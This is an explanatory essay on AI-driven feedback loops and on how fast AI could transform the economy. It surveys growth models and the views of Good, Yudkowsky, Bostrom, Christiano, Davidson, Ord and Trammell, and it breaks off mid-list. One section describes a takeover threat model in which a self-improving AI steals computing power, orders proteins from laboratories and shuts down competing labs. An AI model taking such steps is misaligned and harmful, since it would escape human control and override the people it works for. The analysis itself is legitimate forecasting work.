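# How fast could automation by AI agents transform the economy?

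## How automation can feed back on itself, and what counts as fast

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent fixing a program, for example, can read the code, change it, run it, look at the errors and try again. Companies now use agents for programming, office work and research, including research that produces better AI. Automation could therefore speed itself up, since better agents can help make still better ones. Economists and AI researchers give estimates ranging from days to decades for how long a transition to a radically changed economy would then take, partly because they are measuring different things.

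### The software, hardware and economic loops

In a feedback loop, the output of each round becomes an input to the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described one for AI in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods that produce better AI, on a fixed stock of chips. Agents at an AI company propose changes to how it trains its models, write the code and test the changes in small experiments. The company then trains its next model with the changes that worked. The new model is either a better researcher or needs less computing power to run, so the same chips can run more copies of it. It then starts proposing changes of its own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) singles out this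 loop for the near term, partly because a company can put an improved system to work on its own research almost immediately. The main delay is training. A new leading model takes about three months to train, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), though fine-tuning a finished model takes far less time.

In the hardware loop, agents help engineers at firms such as Nvidia and TSMC design a better chip. A factory makes it, AI companies install it, and the extra computing power trains and runs more capable agents, which go back to chip design. In a more physical version, AI and robots make more chips by building and running more chip factories, and even mining the raw materials. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the two versions as separate loops because their delays differ so much. Building a new factory takes years. Existing production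 lines can start making a new design within weeks, but by their rough estimate it takes about a year to make as many chips as the world already has.

In the economic loop, more capable AI raises output, part of the income pays for more chips, data and research, and these produce more capable AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this loop both to a whole economy, where output means GDP, and to a single AI company, where it means revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop is already operating at the company scale. They also note that AI companies get most of the money they spend from investors, not customers, so expectations can drive the loop before the output exists, and could presumably stall it too.

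Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain why economists take the whole-economy version of this feedback seriously. An economy can reinvest its output in machines, but it can do so in people only very slowly, if at all. If AI systems can stand in for workers, buying more computers adds labour, so labour also grows with investment.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "generation time", borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics, for the time one full trip round a loop takes. A trip takes months for software and years for chip factories.

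### Why a loop alone does not mean acceleration

Feedback loops are common and don't always lead to explosive growth. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, and that loop alone did not cause an explosion. Whether a loop speeds up depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and puts a tenth of them, 2 units, back in, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. If it later has 400 units of input and produces 40, then 4 go back in and growth is still 1 percent. The system is feeding itself, but its growth has not accelerated. If the 400 units instead produce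 80, then 8 go back in and growth is 2 percent; if 800 units then produce 320, growth is 4 percent. If we change the example so that the 400 units produce only 30, then 3 go back in and growth falls to 0.75 percent, and it will keep falling if the pattern continues.

In research, the disappointing case is familiar because of diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more research effort than the one before. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which all needed many more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

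Economists measure the strength of each link in a loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If 1 percent more researchers make 0.6 percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticities along a loop multiply, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI finds new improvements 0.8 percent faster. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

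The total also includes the direct effect of past progress on new progress, which diminishing returns reduce. If this effect is 0.3, the total is 0.7, and 1 percent better algorithms raise the pace of improvement by 0.7 percent. Progress then accelerates in absolute terms, but growth in percent per year falls because the pace has risen by a smaller percentage than the level of the algorithms. The threshold is therefore a total of 1. Above it, growth in percent rises as AI improves, even with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

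### The growth equation

The same threshold appears in an equation that much of the literature uses in one form or another:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI (its capability, or the efficiency of its software), dA/dt is how fast A rises, k is a constant that sets the initial pace, and r is the total elasticity from the last paragraph, which the equation holds constant.

Suppose A starts at 1, with a growth rate that would double it in one year if the rate stayed constant, so k is about 0.69. The initial growth rate is then the same for every r, and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

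| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time to reach 16 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 years | 1.69 | 2.39 | 3.38 | 8.7 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 0.85 years | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 2.2 years |

The fastest and slowest cases are only about four months apart after one doubling, but more than six years apart after four. With even slightly noisy measurements of progress, it would be hard to tell the cases apart early on, when knowing which case applies would be most useful.

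At r = 1 growth is exponential. Below 1 it is slower than exponential, though A never stops rising. Above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just under 2.9 years in this example. This is singular growth, in which A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects that to happen literally. The claim is that the curve might fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, before some limit takes over. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a definite date, as Ord shows for a loop with a minimum generation time.

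The equation also shows what changes when AI does the research. Ord starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, and β is larger when new ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1−β, which is below 1, so A's percentage growth rate falls over time. If AI systems are the researchers and A measures how efficiently their software uses computing power, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1+λ−β.

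If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a fixed human staff gives an r of 0.6, and growth fades. With AI researchers, r is 1.2 and growth accelerates, because the results of research now enlarge the research staff, even though ideas are as hard to find as before. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, automation raises r only from 0.2 to 0.6, so growth still fades. Good treated full automation as enough to guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object because full automation can leave r below 1.

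Forethought and Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent. The ratio is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they generally differ. In the first example above, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio is also called "returns to research", and some estimates of it for AI software are above 1 and others below.

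A software loop that is too weak to accelerate alone could still contribute to runaway growth when combined with other loops. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that runaway growth depends on the combined strength of the technological and economic loops against diminishing returns. Acceleration that relies on the hardware and economic loops would be slower, however, because those loops have longer generation times.

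### Three speeds

So far A has stood for "AI" rather loosely. Ord is uneasy about this, because in the derivation above A is efficiency, and the amount of AI labour explodes through many more copies of a researcher who is no cleverer than before. The problem gets worse when people move from AI to the economy, because there are at least three speeds to distinguish: how fast AI capability rises, how fast technology in general advances (medicines, materials, machines, energy), and how fast total output grows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also keep these apart in their plain-language article *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They say that abundant machine intelligence may greatly boost other technology and the production of goods and services if it is deployed throughout the economy, which is a big condition.

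AI capabilities can improve much faster than technology as a whole. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but they also allow that AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators' questions must be answered.

The software loop can also accelerate faster than economic output, because it needs little more than AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model narrow capability, which improves algorithms, separately from broad capability, which produces things people pay for. Narrow capability might accelerate in work that a computer can check quickly, such as coding and parts of mathematics, while broad capability improves slowly. In their model, AI research can accelerate without GDP growth accelerating.

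Economic growth can also speed up without a software explosion. Trammell and Korinek, in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating all of production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if nobody automated research. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it on its own.

Researchers use the key terms inconsistently. Chan and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability going to infinity in finite time, which is far more demanding. Both definitions are about capability. "Recursive self-improvement" is used even less consistently. According to a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some people apply the phrase to any feedback at all and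 others only to AI that improves itself with full autonomy.

### Explosive growth and a radically changed economy

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in a year, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. That means growth of more than 30 percent, about ten times today's rate. They compare output with its earlier peak so that a quick recovery from a crash does not count.

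An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years and is about a third larger after a decade. If it grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade.

The 30 percent threshold is a convention, and not everyone uses it. In their technical paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call any growth that is faster than exponential "explosive". By their definition, growth that rose from 3 percent to 3.1 and then 3.2 would be explosive, while a steady 30 percent would not. Growth could also stay below 30 percent and still be extremely fast. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), world growth rises linearly from about 2 percent to 18 percent a year by 2045, a rate at which output doubles roughly every four years.

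A radically changed economy is therefore better defined by how it works than by a growth rate alone. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines can do essentially all work, including making more machines. Growth is far higher than before, and a much smaller share of income goes to workers. Wages might rise or fall, because workers' share would be shrinking while total income grew rapidly.

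### What the three views are about

The fastest view, which is almost entirely about AI capability, is that the decisive change takes days to months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known defender, expects no boom in the economic statistics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his remark that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Since this forecast has growth staying normal until the catastrophe, GDP data can hardly count against it before it is too late to act.

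People who expect the change to take years are mostly considering technology in general. They expect AI research to speed up first and then speed up other research and industry, though experiments, chips and factories would still limit the pace. They expect output to grow within years as a result, possibly at explosive rates.

People who think the change will take decades are talking about output, which depends on how quickly firms reorganise and how long it takes to build power stations. They can accept very rapid gains in AI capability and still expect the economy to take a generation to catch up.

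## The view that the decisive change takes days to months

People who expect the decisive change within days or months build on an argument by Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He had made much the same argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and stop needing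 to work.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine could improve on its designer by less than the one before. If the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, that machine designs one that is 5 percent better, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good's argument needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out: a gain in intelligence has to produce an equal gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design. The argument also gives no timescale.

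### Solomonoff's arithmetic

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, started from the observation that computing power per dollar doubled about every four years. He assumed that the pace depends on how many computer scientists are at work. Once there are as many AIs doing this research as humans, the community is twice as large and the next doubling takes two years.

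Ord restates the idea in a simpler form. AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes them 1 year, then six months, then three:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Mathematically, this is singular growth, and nearly all of the gain comes at the end, so a process that lasts years can have a decisive part that lasts weeks or days. The researchers are only 4 times as fast as at the start after three years, and 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. By the tenth doubling they are 1,024 times as fast, less than a day and a half remains before the singularity, and the next doubling takes about 17 hours.

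The example leaves out diminishing returns to research. Solomonoff's own equations also give slower growth, because they include the need to buy machines. If yearly spending is enough, at the starting price, to buy AI equal to the entire human computer science community, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. He read the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. Even the fastest of these cases takes years, and the whole process could shrink to months only if it didn't depend on chip factories.

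### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to was called k. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay, which lengthened the loop's generation time. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster.

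Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. If k is well below 1, self-improvement dies out and life continues much as before. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. He expects k to be well above 1 and the delays to be short, because an AI can rewrite its own software and rent or steal more computing power without waiting for anyone to build a factory. He points out that an investment that multiplies your money by 1.001 in an hour is much better than one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, if you can keep reinvesting. Reinvested every hour, the first would multiply your money more than 6,000-fold over the year. An AI that could choose would therefore take the quick gains first.

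He is less definite about the timescale than his reputation suggests. He says the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond any human at thinking, "might be months or years, or days or seconds". In his example of what comes next, the AI works out how to predict protein structures and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom proteins, some within 72 hours. It then uses the proteins to build molecular machines that build better computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, and the later steps did not follow. AlphaFold is a narrow tool and designing molecular machines is a much harder problem, so this doesn't refute his argument, but it shows that AI could reach one of his milestones without an intelligence explosion.

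### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are large is the history of the human brain. Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. The improvement also didn't need vastly more hardware, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.

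He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, more efficient brains would have shrunk, because a smaller brain could do the same work on less food. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concludes that better brain "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Natural selection improved brains blindly and never used the brains it produced to design better ones, as an AI would. Yudkowsky argues that if natural selection could still make steady progress, an AI that gets better at improving itself as it becomes more intelligent should progress at a rapidly accelerating pace. He expects a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve rapidly, with only a narrow range in which it makes slow, steady progress on its own.

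One objection to this argument is that selection for intelligence probably intensified over time, so steady progress could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but replies that returns can't have fallen very far. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and needs 875 generations to do so in a population of half a million. Mutations with much smaller advantages would hardly have spread.

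The other is that humans outdid chimpanzees largely because of language, which let knowledge accumulate across people and generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, so making an AI smarter than us might not bring a comparable jump. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99 percent of the way over any such threshold. He may be right, but this is a judgement of plausibility that we can't settle from the fossil record.

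I think the evolutionary evidence counts against sharply diminishing returns on the way up to human intelligence, but we can infer much less from it about returns above that level. Evolution also tested each design over an animal's lifetime, which makes it a poor model for research that takes hours or days.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

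rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so optimization power rises as the system becomes more intelligent.

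The ratio fits the growth equation from the previous section. Suppose optimization power is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, r is 1 and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, r is 2 and intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, r is 0 and intelligence grows linearly.

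Bostrom calls the rise from roughly human level to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a slow rise improbable, partly because enough computing power might already exist when somebody found the right software. The formula can't establish that a slow rise is improbable, because nobody had measured one of its two quantities near human level: recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make the system more intelligent.

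### AI researchers on chips that already exist

The present-day version needs no molecular machines to get started. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a capable AI researcher already has the chips to run many copies. Solomonoff made a related point in 1985: the second intelligent machine would be much cheaper to produce than the first, because one can copy the first one's memory. As a hypothetical example, 100,000 copies working at ten times human speed would do a million researcher-days of thinking every day, though they would have to share the company's chips with their experiments.

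The most detailed attempt to estimate how long this change would take is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It measures the time from an "automated coder" to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", also matches the best human at research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

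At first, automated coding speeds up experiments, until the supply of chips limits them and further progress depends increasingly on research taste. After that, new ideas get harder to find, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If its taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no additional chips. In the fastest simulations, the step from superhuman researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration fades and has to wait for more computing power.

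With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, chose in December 2025, the model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were 30 and 60 percent. He raised the three-year estimate so much mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, which could help if software alone wasn't enough.

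So even a leading forecaster of a fast takeoff thought this interval was more likely than not to last over a year. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its dates, and the group describes many of the model's settings as intuitive guesses. A note for METR (2026) also criticises how much a single setting changes the predicted date of the automated coder. The AI Futures Project has revised its modelling since it gave the December odds, most recently in August 2026.

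### Why one laboratory might be enough

People who hold this view expect little warning from economic statistics because the software loop can run inside one company. If the company uses its chips to improve its next model instead of serving customers, it has nothing new to sell, and GDP barely changes. GDP figures also come out weeks after the quarter they cover, so a burst of a few months could be over before they appear.

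The shape of the curve could also turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose two companies follow a smooth version of the four-year curve above, with one a week behind the other. After two years, the follower's researchers are about 1 percent slower than the leader's. When the leader reaches its tenth doubling, the follower's researchers are about six times slower. Yudkowsky argues that a leader in this position could restrict or shut down its competitors, and would have no reason to sell them its discoveries. The outcome would then depend on the leading AI's goals, even if the rest of the economy had changed little.

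Besides a strong software loop, this view requires the AI to turn its intelligence into power over the physical world quickly. This second requirement has less support. Yudkowsky appeals partly to the possibility that a much smarter mind would find methods we can't foresee, as people in the eleventh century couldn't foresee ours. He admits that this appeal is awkward, because no fact could count against it, and he says his case should stand without it.

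### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a single winner in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. In Yudkowsky's account of the position, progress comes from an economy of contributors who trade with each other, and no single AI supplies more than a tiny part of it. An AI that discovers a useful improvement gains more by selling it to many others than by keeping it to itself. Those who fall behind can buy or copy what the leaders know, so leads stay small.

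Hanson expected the world economy eventually to double between once a year and once a month, far above the usual threshold for explosive growth. But because the whole economy would produce this growth, it would show up in output, and people would have some chance to react.

Yudkowsky replied that sharing depends on whether knowledge can transfer from one system to another. China could grow faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that already existed. Chimpanzees couldn't import the genes behind human brains, so they fell further behind. AI systems with very different designs might likewise be unable to use each other's improvements. He also doubted that having many contributors helps much, and cited the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet.

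Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and this made Yudkowsky take Hanson's scenario more seriously. The designs of leading AI models have since become more alike, and most now use the transformer. This makes improvements easier to transfer between models when companies don't keep them secret. But Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting one winner was always that the returns from reinvesting intelligence would be large enough for the leader to pull away before anyone could copy it. His answer to Hanson therefore depends on that claim, which the evolutionary evidence doesn't settle.

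## The view that the change takes years

People who expect the change to take years rather than months give four reasons. Weaker AI systems will come first and transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. Every round of improvement takes time. A research project can use only a limited number of researchers at once. And experiments, construction and medical trials can go only as fast as the physical processes they depend on.

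### Weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the first of these arguments in his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI's change from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People disagreed about when such a change would start and end, so Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects output to double over eight years before it doubles over two.

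His "slow" takeoff would still be much faster than today's growth of roughly 3 percent a year. Output has to grow by about 9 percent a year to double in eight years, and by about 19 percent a year to double in four.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both claims are true, the strongest AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed enormously, and whoever builds it will have rivals with systems nearly as good.

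Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the post. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI, but not that it would have nearly the same effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of the impact. He also thinks there are thresholds in the outside world. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up vaccination, because design already takes little of the total time. So he expects GDP to stay on trend until an AI is capable enough to get around such obstacles altogether.

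Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, so that ability could jump as a side effect of something else. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution shows that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in generality, whatever evolution was selecting for.

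So far, Christiano has been right that companies can find AI useful before it matches people at everything. But world growth is nowhere near 9 percent, so his test hasn't settled the dispute, and both sides expected fairly ordinary GDP figures at this stage. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

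The argument also lacks a reason to think that a weaker system would come years before a stronger one. Even if a weaker system always comes first, it might come only a few hours or weeks earlier.

### Davidson's estimate of the interval

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, was an early attempt to build a full economic model of AI takeoff. It tries to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they made it a priority. At the starting point, AI could already add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

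The model measures progress in effective compute, or computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. If a better algorithm does the same job with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess was that AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that could do 20 percent of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

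He then estimated how long companies would take to cover this distance. Better chips, better software and higher spending would together raise effective compute about threefold a year if AI gave no help, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A more careful estimate with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years. When he assumed that AI would automate part of the research and part of the economy along the way, this fell to about five.

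Davidson ran the model many times with different settings. The median interval was 2.9 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. His own median was 3 years, but he widened the range to 0.3 to 20 years because the model left out sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and deploying AI. The 10,000-fold distance is also a guess with only weak support from biology and machine learning, so these figures shouldn't count for much on their own.

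Davidson's model is also less reassuring than "years" might suggest, because he expected the next step, from AI that matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks to superintelligence, to take less than a year. He reasoned that full automation would multiply software research effort by more than ten. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

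Newer models have largely replaced it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focuses on the software loop and argues that its feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The AI Futures Model adds research taste. Davidson and colleagues link several fields of research to each other and to the economy that funds them. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years.

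### Every trip round the loop takes time

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, improvement is continuous, and each gain immediately starts helping with the next. A real AI company has to finish a round of work before it can use the results in the next. Ord shows that this delay makes singular growth much harder to achieve.

He writes T_n for the time that the nth trip round the loop takes, and ΔA_n for the amount that this trip adds to capability, A. His theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

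ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

The first condition means that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. The second means that the gains add up without limit. Both are necessary, because finitely many trips can't produce an infinite gain, however large the gain from each trip is.

Suppose each trip takes six months. The first multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, then by 8 and 16.

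| Time since the start | Gain in this trip | Capability | Average doubling time in this trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 8 | 3 months |
| 18 months | 8 times | 64 | 2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 1,024 | 1.5 months |

Capability is up 1,024-fold after two years and, if the pattern continues, about two million-fold after three. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but capability doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, because there are only two trips a year and capability is finite after each. In Solomonoff's example it does, because each trip takes half as long as the one before.

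Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. He considers it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. AI would first improve exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth would then accelerate as automation shortened the generation times. Once these were as short as they could be, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

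None of this makes the explosion slow, because whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, is a poor guide to its speed. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth trip around the loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first 22 months, and three months later it has 620 digits. This growth isn't singular, because the trip times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite sum. In the second loop, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but A takes about a hundred years to reach infinity and rises by only about 69 in the first fifty.

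Ord says that faster research could be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

The theorem therefore rules out very little on a scale of months or years. The actual length of each trip around the loop matters more. In Ord's examples, a trip takes decades if it involves building a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips, months if it improves pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and seconds if it improves the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

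If a company needs three months to train each new model, it can produce at most four generations a year. Doubling capability with each generation would give a 16-fold gain in a year. This is very fast, but people would have some time to notice and react between models. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long each generation takes, which would replace some of the guesses with measurements.

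### A research project can use only so many researchers

Most models of the software loop assume that more researchers always help. In the Jones equation from the first section, progress depends on L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress about 32,000 times as fast. At that speed, a year's research would take under 17 minutes.

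Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply or quickly. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

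Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or AIs work on them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology." Examples would include an accurate factory simulator, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

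In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, so historical data are little evidence of what happens when AI makes researchers abundant.

The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the usual conclusions about an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't rise indefinitely.

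*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that ten years could bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress if λ is 0.75 and the number of effective researchers grows fivefold a year. The calculation keeps λ constant even as the number of effective researchers grows almost ten-million-fold, so the estimate could be much lower if λ falls. A note in the paper credits Trammell with the point that λ might fall, because a growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to split.

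For AI research, the limits have two main sources. First, experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. Many of the computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at the same time but can't remove the waiting within each run. Whether there would be enough chips for all these experiments is a separate problem. Second, a million AI researchers need to coordinate so that they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising ideas.

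AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows about a project, and it can read code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies can share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI developers may eventually be able to make their systems more varied than a human team, but today's systems are much less varied.

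Experimental evidence is limited. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one laboratory of AI agents with three that worked in parallel and could read each other's papers. The three reached given levels of performance sooner, but they cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the one, and some of the extra work was redundant. *GitSwarm* (2026) reports progress on longer research tasks when agents share a repository of code and results, but cautions that this doesn't show how much the sharing helped.

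These experiments are far too small to show where the limit is. Three laboratories are not much like a million researchers, and better coordination software could change the result. Trammell himself thinks automating research will probably still cause a technological explosion. His argument is a good reason to distrust precise dates from models that omit parallelization, but nobody has measured whether the limit would cause a delay of weeks or years.

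### Experiments and trials in physical time

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks "powerful AI" could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

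Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task when everything else stays the same, and lists five things that could limit it:

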